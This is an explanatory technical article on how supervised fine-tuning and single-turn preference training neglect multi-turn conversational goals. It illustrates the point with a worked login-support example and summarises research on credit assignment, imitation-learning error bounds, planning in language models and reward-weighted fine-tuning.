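# How supervised fine-tuning and pairwise preference training miss long-horizon goals in dialogue

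## A conversation as a sequence of decisions

A dialogue model is a language model that answers people in conversation, such as a general assistant or a customer-service agent. Developers usually take a model that has learned to continue text and train it further in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give high probability to the replies in recorded conversations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs, typically two replies to the same message, so that it favours the preferred one more strongly than a fixed reference model does.

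In their usual form, both methods train a model on one reply at a time. Many conversations have a goal that takes several replies to reach, and a reply that helps reach it can look poor on its own. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a seller who opens with too high a price, which is a bad reply in isolation but may be a good one as part of a plan to raise the final price. To state exactly what one-reply training leaves out, researchers use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for the consequences of its actions.

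### The login example

An invented example gives each term a number. A customer tells a company's support chat that their login fails. In 60% of such cases the customer has forgotten the password, and in the other 40% the account is locked. The agent cannot see which of the two is the cause.

The agent can immediately send instructions for resetting the password. These work for a forgotten password but not for a locked account, and customers give up if the instructions fail, so the conversation succeeds with probability 0.6. Alternatively, the agent can first ask a question, such as whether the page shows a message about a lock, and then send the instructions that fit the answer. This succeeds with probability 0.9 rather than 1 because a few customers misread the page or leave.

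Of every 100 conversations the company has recorded, 20 begin with the agent asking the question, and 18 of those succeed. The other 80 begin with the reset instructions, and 48 of those succeed, so the overall success rate is 66%.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing language models on this kind of problem. A user's request has several possible meanings, and a simulated user has one of them in mind. The model has to decide whether to ask a question, what to ask and when to stop asking. The model's score covers the whole dialogue. It gets 1 for settling on the right meaning, minus penalties for the text it wrote and for questions that did not help.

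### History, reply and user

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, set out the general process as follows, apart from small changes of notation. The user opens with a message $u_1$ and the model gives a reply $a_1$. The user answers with $u_2$, the model replies with $a_2$, and so on for $T$ turns, where a turn is one reply together with the user message it answers. The history at turn $t$ is everything said up to the point where the model must reply:

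$$s_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \dots, u_t).$$

The model acts as a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives each possible reply $a$ a probability given the history $s$. The user's next message is random, with probabilities that depend on the history and the model's reply, so the model influences the next history without controlling it. In reinforcement learning, this is called a Markov decision process, with the history as the state and the reply as the action. Gao and colleagues score only the finished conversation.

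The user is unpredictable partly because they know things the model does not. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) represents this private information as $z$ and lets the user's messages depend on it. In the login example, $z$ is the cause of the failure. The history can still serve as the state, because averaging over the possible causes gives definite probabilities for what the customer will write next, and those are all the model can use.

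Judging replies in old transcripts is harder. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, proves that when a hidden fact influenced the recorded actions, the text and outcomes may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. If the company's agents had a second screen that showed which accounts were locked, and asked their question only in those cases, comparing success rates in the transcripts would mean comparing questions put to locked-out customers with instructions sent to forgetful ones. The difference would not show which reply suits a given customer. The login example assumes there is no such screen, so both openings meet the same mix of causes, but this is not guaranteed in real support records.

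### Return, value and advantage

Let $r_t$ be the reward, meaning the score that arrives after turn $t$. The return is the total reward from a given turn to the end of the conversation:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

In the login example, every reward is zero except the last, which is 1 if the customer logs in. Many authors multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each turn of delay. Here $\gamma = 1$, so a late success counts as much as an early one.

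*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) defines three further quantities in the standard way. The Q-value of a reply to a given history is the expected return from giving that reply and then following the policy. The value of a history is the expected return before the policy chooses a reply, which is the average of the Q-values weighted by how often the policy picks each reply. The advantage of a reply is its Q-value minus the value of the history.

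$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

If the history is only the customer's first message and the policy is that of the recorded agents, the value is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.66$, the success rate in the records.

| First reply | How often agents choose it | Q-value | Advantage |
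|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 20% | 0.90 | +0.24 |
| Send reset instructions | 80% | 0.60 | −0.06 |

The advantages sum to zero when weighted by how often agents give each reply: $0.2 \times 0.24 - 0.8 \times 0.06 = 0$. This is true for any policy, because an advantage compares the value of a reply with the average value under that policy. If every agent asked the question every time, the value of the history would rise to 0.9 and the advantage of the question would fall to zero, even though the question would be as useful as before.

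Q-values also depend on the policy. The 0.9 figure assumes that agents act on the answer. An agent who asked the question but sent reset instructions regardless of the answer would succeed at most 60% of the time, and the question's Q-value would drop accordingly. Shani and colleagues argue from this dependence against asking raters to compare single replies. Whether a chatbot should answer at once or ask for details depends on how the user responds and what the chatbot then does with the response, and a rater who sees only the two candidate replies has to guess both.

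Questions also take up the user's time. If each extra turn carries a penalty $c$, asking remains the better opening as long as $c$ is below 0.3, the gap between the Q-values. Designers set this penalty differently, depending on their judgement about users. Zeng and colleagues measure effort by the number of turns and the length of messages, and they cap the penalty for a whole conversation at 0.01, where full success at the task earns 1. The 0.3 gained by asking the login question is far larger than that penalty.

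### Credit assignment, by turn and by token

The Q-values above came from assumed probabilities. A training method has to estimate Q-values, often from only an outcome reward, which is a single score given at the end of the conversation. Credit assignment means working out how much each turn contributed to that score.

The outcome of one conversation reveals little about any single reply in it. Two of the 20 recorded conversations that open with the question fail, so a good opening receives a score of 0, while 48 of those that open with the instructions score 1. Averaging over many conversations solves this problem when there are two possible openings and hundreds of identical complaints, but real histories seldom repeat word for word. The problem is worse in longer conversations. Zhang points out that if a model errs at turn 3 and then does dozens of things right, a single final score penalises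 all of them alike. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found that in both training and evaluation, a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as the number of steps grows. The problem arises even when the task consists only of asking questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) starts from a final score for how much of the needed information the model drew out, less a penalty for length, and adds a separate reward for each question because the final score does not show which questions were good.

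A decision in a conversation can be defined as a whole reply or as a single token, which is a word or a piece of one. A language model writes each reply token by token, so the same conversation is both a short sequence of replies and a long sequence of tokens. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits credit assignment into two questions: which replies helped to bring about the outcome, and which choices mattered within each reply. Zhou and colleagues nest a token-level process, which produces each reply, inside a turn-level process, which links the replies together.

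The two views differ first in how many decisions they count in a conversation. In one software-repair set-up that Zhang cites, models averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or some 2,000 tokens per turn. A method that treats every token as a decision has to carry the final score back across all the tokens the model wrote. Treating a whole reply as one decision makes the chain much shorter, but the possible actions then include every text the model might write, which is too many to list.

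For dialogue, the more important difference is that the user acts between replies but not between tokens. While the model writes a reply, the text changes only by the tokens it adds. The login question helps only through the customer's answer, so the turn is the natural unit for goals of this kind.

### The one-step choice

When $T = 1$, the decision process is a contextual bandit, in which the learner receives a context, makes one choice and gets a score, after which the process ends. Gao and colleagues describe how developers commonly reduce dialogue to this case by treating the conversation so far as one long context and training only the last reply.

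Treating a conversation as a bandit problem leaves out two things. Each reply in a conversation helps determine the next history, whereas the contexts in a bandit don't depend on what the learner does. A bandit also has no later turns, so the Q-value of a reply is just its immediate reward. Suppose a rater scores the first reply in the login example by whether it solves the problem immediately. The instructions score 0.6 on average and the question scores zero, because asking a question doesn't by itself get the user logged in. A learner that maximises this score will always send the instructions and succeed 60% of the time, which is worse than the agents in the records.

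That result comes from the rater's scores, not from the one-step form. If the rater had scored the question at 0.9 and the instructions at 0.6, the same learner would have chosen the question. A bandit can learn far-sighted replies if each score accounts for how the reply affects the rest of the conversation, but it is hard to know what that effect will be.

### Two senses of "myopic"

Researchers often call SFT and single-turn preference training myopic, as Zhou and colleagues do. The word can describe either the training or the trained model.

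A training objective is myopic if its term for a turn does not depend on what happens after that turn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write the reward-maximising version as

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\, r(s,a),$$

which is ordinary reinforcement learning with the discount factor set to zero. Behaviour is myopic if the model's replies take no account of their later effects, as when a support model sends reset instructions to everyone.

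A model trained on a myopic objective can still act with foresight. If the recorded agents had asked their question every time, a model trained to imitate them would ask it too, and would succeed in 90% of cases even though its training didn't use outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues use this in their method. An overseer predicts how useful an action will be later and adds the prediction to the immediate reward. The objective is still myopic because it doesn't include the action's actual consequences. The model nevertheless learns to act with foresight, though only as much as the overseer has.

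Models trained to predict the next token offer a different kind of evidence. Anthropic reported that its Claude model internally represents possible rhyme words before it writes a line of verse. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested for the same behaviour in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference in a model's internal activity between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another, and added that difference at a single position near the end of a couplet's first line. The second line then tended to end in the new rhyme, and its earlier words changed to suit it. When steered from "sing" towards words like "light", one model wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing". The researchers also took unsteered couplets, removed the first line and the last word of the second,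 and had the model complete what remained. In every model, the original rhyme came back more often than expected by chance, so the earlier words in the line already made that rhyme more likely.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, explains that a model computes internal results at each word that it can reuse at later words, and that training adjusts those results to help the later predictions as well as the next one. The essay also reports informal experiments that blocked the adjustment for later predictions. Performance fell very little in a model of 117 million parameters and more in larger models, but the essay gives no figures, so the experiments are weak support for this mechanism.

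None of this amounts to planning a conversation. When a model plans a rhyme, it writes the line itself, without interruption. According to the essay, the text in this kind of training exists before the model predicts it, so a prediction never changes what comes next, and the model gains nothing by steering events. An imitator can learn to anticipate how a customer will answer a question, but it learns whether to ask the question only from the agents it imitates, who asked one time in five.

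## What supervised fine-tuning learns from recorded conversations

To make the recorded replies more probable, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over the recorded conversations $D$ and $a_t$ is the reply that the human agent gave. The same sum appears outside dialogue. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *UI-Copilot*, use it to begin training a model that operates phone apps, with taps and swipes in place of replies. Because a language model writes a reply token by token, the logarithm for each reply is itself a sum of one logarithm per token. SFT is therefore next-token prediction on a particular kind of text.

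### The lowest loss copies the demonstrators

Take a single history $s$, and let $p(a \mid s)$ be the share of demonstrators (here, the recorded agents) who gave reply $a$. The average loss at that history splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a p(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how much the demonstrators' replies vary, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the demonstrators' frequencies. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each reply exactly as often as the demonstrators did.

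In the login example, a model that asks the question with probability $q$ has a loss of $-0.2\log q - 0.8\log(1-q)$ on its first reply. The loss is lowest at $q = 0.2$, where it is 0.50. A model that asked 90% of the time would get 87% of customers logged in, compared with 66% for the agents, but its loss would be 1.86. SFT would train this better model back towards asking 20% of the time.

The loss does not depend on a conversation's outcome. If all 20 conversations that opened with the question had failed and the other 80 had succeeded, the loss on the first reply would be unchanged at every value of $q$, and SFT would still produce a model that asks 20% of the time. In the original records, the two failures that followed a question push the model towards asking as strongly as any two of the 18 successes. Outcomes affect training only if developers use them to filter or weight the conversations.

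The 66% success rate also depends on the model sampling its replies according to their probabilities. If developers set it to give the most probable reply every time, it will always send the reset instructions and succeed in 60% of cases. This setting helps when the most common reply is also the best one, because it removes the demonstrators' occasional mistakes, but in the login example it removes the better reply.

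### Knowledge and goals missing from the transcript

Suppose instead that the agents have a screen showing which accounts are locked, so they never need to ask. They send unlocking instructions to the 40% of customers with locked accounts and reset instructions to the 60% who forgot their passwords, and everyone logs in. If the customers' first messages look alike, the transcripts contain the same history followed by two different replies, in a 60:40 ratio.

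SFT reproduces that ratio, but the model has no screen, so its choice of reply is unrelated to the cause of the problem. It succeeds with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. The agents it copies succeed every time, and sending everyone reset instructions would succeed 60% of the time. The model also will not ask the question that could make up for the missing screen, because nobody in the records asks it. More transcripts of the same kind would not help.

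Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, mention this kind of "privileged information" as a possible reason why imitation fails in robotics. In customer support, the company could add the contents of the screen to the history if it had recorded them and the deployed model had access to the same screen.

Transcripts can also omit the demonstrators' goals. Perhaps the 20% of agents who ask the question earn a bonus for solved cases, while the other 80% earn one for short chats. If the transcripts don't record which bonus each agent was working towards, SFT copies the mix of both behaviours. A company that wants solved cases then gets a model that opens most of its conversations without asking the question.

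### Errors that compound

SFT trains the model on histories that the demonstrators helped to produce. Once deployed, the model helps to produce the histories itself. If it sends an odd reply, the customer may answer with something unlike anything in the records, and the model's next reply then becomes less reliable. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss of performance can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

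$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ turns, with each turn costing between 0 and 1, and $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the model chooses differently from the demonstrator, measured on the demonstrator's own histories. One factor of $T$ appears because the model can err on any turn, and the other because one error can raise the cost of every remaining turn.

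If a model makes an error on 1% of turns, the chance of at least one error in 20 turns is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. How much harm an error does depends on whether the conversation recovers from it.

| Turns | Chance of at least one slip | Expected bad turns if a slip spoils only its own turn | Expected bad turns if the first slip spoils everything after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
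| 20 | 18% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 33% | 0.4 | 7.2 |

Going from 20 turns to 40 doubles the number of bad turns if the conversation recovers at once, and multiplies it by almost four if it never does. Ross and colleagues point out that the cost does grow quadratically in some problems, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. They also show when it grows more slowly. Suppose the model's error rate is $\epsilon$ on the histories it produces itself, and a single wrong choice adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. Many slips in customer support are recoverable in this sense, since an agent can apologise and send the right instructions, but a reply that makes the customer close the chat is not recoverable.

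Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), collects training data on the model's own histories. The current model acts, an expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken, and training resumes on all the data collected so far. In the login example, support agents would read the model's chats and write the reply they would have sent at each point. This takes a lot of expert time. It also doesn't change how the model chooses its opening, because agents who ask the question one time in five will write it in one label in five.

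The quadratic bound applies when each turn is scored separately. If a conversation receives a single final score between 0 and 1, a slip can lower that score by at most 1, however early it comes. The expected loss is therefore at most the chance of a slip, which is 18% in the 20-turn example. That chance grows with the length of the conversation, but no faster than $T\epsilon$.

### When imitation escapes the growth with length

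Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain conditions even this growth disappears. SFT is called behaviour cloning in imitation learning. Their analysis starts from the fact that the log-probabilities of the individual replies add up to the log-probability of all the replies in the conversation together. Minimising the SFT loss therefore fits the distribution of whole conversations, although each term in the loss covers only one turn.

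Rohatgi and colleagues restate the guarantee in a form that applies to any final score between 0 and 1. If the learner chooses among $|\Pi|$ candidate policies and has $n$ recorded conversations, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its expected score falls short of the demonstrators' by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The number of turns does not appear in the formula. With a million candidate policies, 100,000 conversations and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most 1.8 percentage points, whether the conversations last 5 turns or 50. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so this calculation illustrates the formula and does not predict a real model's error.

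This is compatible with the classical bound. Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per turn as given and ask what happens as conversations get longer. Over a long conversation, a 1% error rate per turn adds up to a large mismatch with whole recorded conversations, and the SFT loss includes all of it. Given enough conversations, a learner that meets the conditions must reach a lower error rate per turn when the conversations are longer.

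The guarantee has demanding conditions. One of the candidate policies must match the demonstrators exactly, the model must use the same parameters at every turn so that the set of candidates doesn't grow with the length of the conversation, and the total reward must stay within a fixed range. The demonstrators don't have to be good, because the guarantee is only relative to their performance. If they vary their replies to the same history, as the support agents do, then as data accumulates the model approaches their performance more slowly than it would with consistent demonstrators. In one of Foster and colleagues' experiments, where a model learned to complete strings of nested brackets, the error did grow with length.

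Rohatgi and colleagues studied the case where no available policy matches the demonstrators. They compared the model's distribution of whole sequences with the demonstrators' using the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions. In some problems, the best available policy is at a distance of $\epsilon^2$, but SFT picks one at a distance on the order of $\epsilon^2$ times the sequence length, up to a maximum. They proved that any training objective made of separate terms for each step can lead to error that grows with sequence length in this way. Another estimator avoids this growth in principle but takes too much computation to be practical.

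Developers often face this kind of mismatch. Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples from language modelling: a network with too little capacity to imitate its training text, and a weak model trained on the output of a stronger one. The support agents with the extra screen also break the condition, because a policy that reads only the transcript cannot match people who read the screen.

### Planning in models trained on the next token

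A model that copies a far-sighted expert must also be able to prepare for what it will write later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations of why what a model computes at one token is useful at later ones. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something now that it needs only later. Under "breadcrumbs", whatever helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones.

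One experiment compared models trained normally with models trained with a block that prevented errors on later tokens from adjusting earlier computations. On an artificial task that required preparation, the error was 0.003 with normal training and 1.03 with the block. A model that always output zero would have an error of 1.26. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to prepare for later tokens if the task requires it.

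The effect was much smaller on ordinary text. A 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with the block. A version that could not use information from earlier positions scored 5.33, so the blocked model kept nearly all the benefit of the earlier text. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, though pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) similarly reports that in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, predictions of up to five tokens ahead relied less on pre-cached features than on features directly useful for the next token.

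Rhyming is a better test of planning, because the end of a line limits what can come before it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined where Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters store information about a rhyme they have yet to write. In the larger models, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of completions. The other models continued to rely on the state at the first line's last word.

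This weakens the case for a plan formed in advance, since a model can rhyme by looking back at the word it has to rhyme with. But looking back doesn't explain why the earlier words of the second line changed along with the rhyme in Maar and colleagues' steering experiments.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used a stricter definition of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. To count as planning, an internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word and also shape the words that lead up to it. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "accountant" requires "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the internal features for words like "accountant" made the models less likely to write "an". On couplets,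 the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom shaped the line far in advance. The main experiments used models that had also been trained to follow instructions, so they don't isolate the effect of next-token prediction.

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on artificial data. On text generated by a formal grammar, the computation before the first output token carried information mainly about the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, it also carried a good deal of information about distant tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next token. In general text, Ma and Rui found that their classifiers did no better eight tokens ahead than a guess based on word frequencies.

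These results undermine the claim that next-token training can produce only short-sighted models, but they don't change which replies SFT teaches a model to choose. When developers train on a whole conversation, a prediction error at turn 3 can change how the model processes turn 1, so the model may learn to prepare early for what the agent will write later. However, SFT still trains the model to reproduce the recorded reply at turn 1, even if a different reply would have led to a better ending.

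### Measured results in interactive dialogue

In *PLAYPEN*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) tested SFT on dialogue games, such as describing a word without using certain other words. They collected transcripts of games played by many models and kept about 7,000 successful ones. They then trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 on seven types of game and tested them on new rounds of those games and on other types. The score is the percentage of games played by the rules multiplied by the quality of play in those games.

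They also trained the smaller model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model played each game eight times, and training made replies more likely if they came from attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

| Model | Training | Trained games | Unseen games | General question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None on games | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 |
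| 8 billion parameters | SFT | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| 8 billion parameters | GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| 70 billion parameters | None on games | 37.2 | 47.4 | 60.6 |
| 70 billion parameters | SFT | 53.6 | 54.4 | 44.9 |

On the games it had trained on, the smaller model did far better with SFT than with GRPO. On unseen games, SFT made it slightly worse and GRPO made it clearly better. Horst and colleagues attribute the SFT result to overfitting, meaning that the model learned the details of particular games rather than how to play such games in general. The larger model improved on unseen games with SFT too, so SFT doesn't always fail to generalise. Both models lost more than ten points on general question answering after SFT.

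The experiment provides little evidence about outcomes because the researchers had already removed the unsuccessful games from the SFT data. GRPO also differed from SFT in two ways. It used scores to distinguish better attempts from worse ones, and it trained on the model's own games rather than games played by other models. Either difference could explain the better results on unseen games.

A sales experiment tests long-horizon goals more directly. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) used 31,000 real business conversations to build a sales agent. They compared an SFT model with versions trained further with reinforcement learning against simulated customers. The test conversations also used simulated customers, and a language model judged the results. The SFT model made a sale in 22.2% of conversations and scored 59.1 for compliance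 with sales rules. The researchers' own method, DuCA, balances scores for individual turns against a score for the whole conversation. It made a sale in 24.4% of conversations and scored 66.7 for compliance.

The difference in sales is only 2.2 percentage points, and a gap that small would exceed the usual 95% margin for chance only with about 2,800 test conversations per method. DuCA's training also used simulated customers, unlike the SFT model's, so part of its gain may not carry over to real buyers. The difference in repetition between turns was much larger, at 35.9% for SFT and 2.7% for DuCA, but DuCA's training explicitly penalised repetition.

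Further training on rewards did not reliably improve on imitation. A model trained with REINFORCE++, a reinforcement-learning method, on the sum of the turn and conversation scores made sales in 21.5% of conversations, slightly fewer than the SFT model. When Yang and colleagues trained DuCA on single-turn exchanges, with each reply scored for compliance and conversion, its sales rate fell to 21.6%.

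## Weighting recorded conversations by how they ended

The smallest change that makes SFT take outcomes into account is to delete the failed conversations and train on the rest. Horst and colleagues prepared their game transcripts this way. In the login example, this leaves 66 of the 100 conversations, of which 18 open with the question and 48 open with the reset instructions. A model that copies them asks the question 27% of the time instead of 20%, and gets 68% of customers logged in instead of 66%.

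The gain is small because most of the conversations with the weaker opening also succeeded. Filtering multiplies each opening's share by its success rate, so if $q$ is the probability of asking before filtering and $q'$ the probability afterwards,

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{0.9}{0.6}.$$

Further training on the same 66 conversations has no effect once the model matches them. To improve the model further, the company has to let it talk to new customers and then train it on the conversations that succeed. Each round multiplies the odds of asking by 1.5 again.

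| Rounds of filtering | Model asks the question | Customers logged in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 66% |
| 1 | 27% | 68% |
| 2 | 36% | 71% |
| 3 | 46% | 74% |
| 5 | 65% | 80% |
| 10 | 94% | 88% |

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) taught a 7-billion-parameter model to ask users about their preferences. A second model played a user with a hidden persona. For each task and persona, the researchers simulated ten conversations and kept the one that best helped the original model predict an ideal answer, which GPT-4 had written with access to the persona. They retrained the original model on these conversations, then used the retrained model to generate the next round of conversations. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. With two other simulated users, the win rate peaked at 65% and 62%. When the researchers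 trained only on the questions, the model lost its ability to answer and its win rate fell, so they also trained it on answers from the previous round's model.

Filtering can make the login question more common even though no one scores the question. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which applies weighting to the software that controls language-model agents, proves the general rule that the change in a behaviour's frequency depends on its covariance with the weights. In the login example, the covariance between asking and succeeding is $0.18 - 0.2 \times 0.66 = 0.048$. Dividing by the average weight, 0.66, gives the rise of 7 percentage points. Any behaviour that accompanies success becomes more common, whether or not it contributes to that success. If the most skilled agents happen to greet customers by name, the greeting becomes more common too.

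Outcome-conditioned imitation keeps the failed conversations but labels every conversation with its result. The model learns to predict replies given the label, and developers then prompt it with the label "success". This gives the same answer as one round of filtering, because the share of successful conversations that open with the question is still 18 in 66.

### From a filter to a weight

Many scores have more than two values, so a filter needs a threshold. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) instead weights each conversation by its score. Its method, Refit, is a form of offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded conversations and their scores.

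Let $\tau$ be a whole conversation, $R(\tau) \ge 0$ its final score, and $\pi_0$ the policy that produced the records. The expected score of a new policy $\pi_\theta$ can be written as an average over the old conversations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right].$$

The ratio corrects for how much more or less often the new policy would produce each conversation. It can become very large for conversations that were rare under the old policy, which makes estimates from limited data erratic. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore use the fact that $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$. Replacing the ratio with one plus its logarithm gives a lower bound on the expected score:

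$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}[R(\tau)\log\pi_\theta(\tau)] + \text{constant}.$$

The logarithm again splits into one term per message, and training does not change the user's terms, so only the replies matter:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

Maximising $J$ is SFT with each conversation weighted by its score. If every score is 0 or 1, this is the same as SFT on the filtered conversations. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) likewise shows that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective, and adds a weighting that tightens the bound.

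The bound equals the true expected score only when the new policy is the same as the old one. In the login example, both are 0.66 when the model asks 20% of the time. The bound peaks at 0.67, when the model asks 27% of the time, so one round of training stops there. For a model that asks 90% of the time, the true success rate is 0.87 but the bound is −0.07. Fresh data helps because a new set of conversations gives a new bound, which is exact at the current policy.

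Refit also depends on where the scoring scale starts. If a judge gives 10 to a successful login and 9 to a failed one, the average score is 9.9 after the question and 9.6 after the instructions. The odds of asking then rise by a factor of only 1.03, and the model asks 20.5% of the time.

Mukherjee and colleagues' second method, Swift, removes this dependence by standardising the scores. It generates several conversations from the same starting message, subtracts their average score from each conversation's score, and divides the result by their standard deviation. Conversations that scored below average get a negative weight, so training makes their replies less likely.

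Negative weights also remove the guarantee, because the lower bound holds only for scores of at least zero. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the objective can grow without limit as the probability of a negatively weighted response approaches zero, which eventually ruins the model. In their tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy fell substantially as a model trained this way moved away from the policy that had produced its data. Their method shrinks the negative updates for a response as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Swift makes a single pass over its data by default, which limits how far the model can move.

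### Refit and Swift in question answering

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on six datasets of science, general-knowledge, database and mathematics questions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model held three-turn conversations with a "teacher", who posed a problem, then asked for deeper analysis and finally for an answer. The model attempted 500 tasks from each dataset, three times per task, and the reward was GPT-4o's overall rating of the conversation.

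The four trained baselines used the same conversations. STaR-GATE fine-tuned on the highest-scoring ones, and a variant added distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output. One DPO baseline compared final answers, and the other, StepDPO, compared replies at each step. The researchers ran everything twice, once with and once without a separate reasoning passage before each reply. The table shows their reported accuracies, averaged over the six datasets.

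| Training | Accuracy with reasoning passage | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 34.6% |
| DPO on final answers | 56.0% | 49.1% |
| StepDPO | 56.3% | 48.6% |
| STaR-GATE (filtered SFT) | 57.3% | 64.1% |
| STaR-GATE with distillation | 58.6% | 55.4% |
| Refit | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Swift | 65.9% | 66.2% |

Swift alone had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 12 experiments. Comparing Refit with STaR-GATE shows that adding graded weights to a filter gains about six points with the reasoning passage and nothing without it. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the baselines lose information by reducing scores to a selection or a pair, which may explain the six-point gain but doesn't explain why there was no gain without the reasoning passage.

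These experiments provide little evidence about long-horizon goals, because the teacher followed a script and sent the same next message whatever the model replied, so no reply could draw out useful information. In two further experiments, the model could ask the teacher questions and get answers. Refit and Swift were right in 24% to 28% of cases, compared with 6% and 10% for the untrained model and at most 20% for the other baselines, with standard errors of around six points. But GPT-4o gave the untrained model the highest overall rating in both experiments, although Refit and Swift had used that rating as the reward in training.

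### Winning episodes in PAPRIKA

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn to gather information in general, not just in one game. Its method, PAPRIKA, uses ten groups of tasks, including twenty questions, customer service and murder mysteries. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually attempted each task 20 times, with settings chosen to vary its replies. The researchers treated success in the fewest turns as the best result. A second model or a program checked reported successes, because the simulated environments sometimes labelled failures as wins.

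The first stage was SFT on 17,181 winning episodes. The loss averages each episode's log-probability over the tokens the model wrote, so a long win does not count for more than a short one. The second stage used 5,260 pairs of better and worse episodes and combined a preference loss with the SFT loss.

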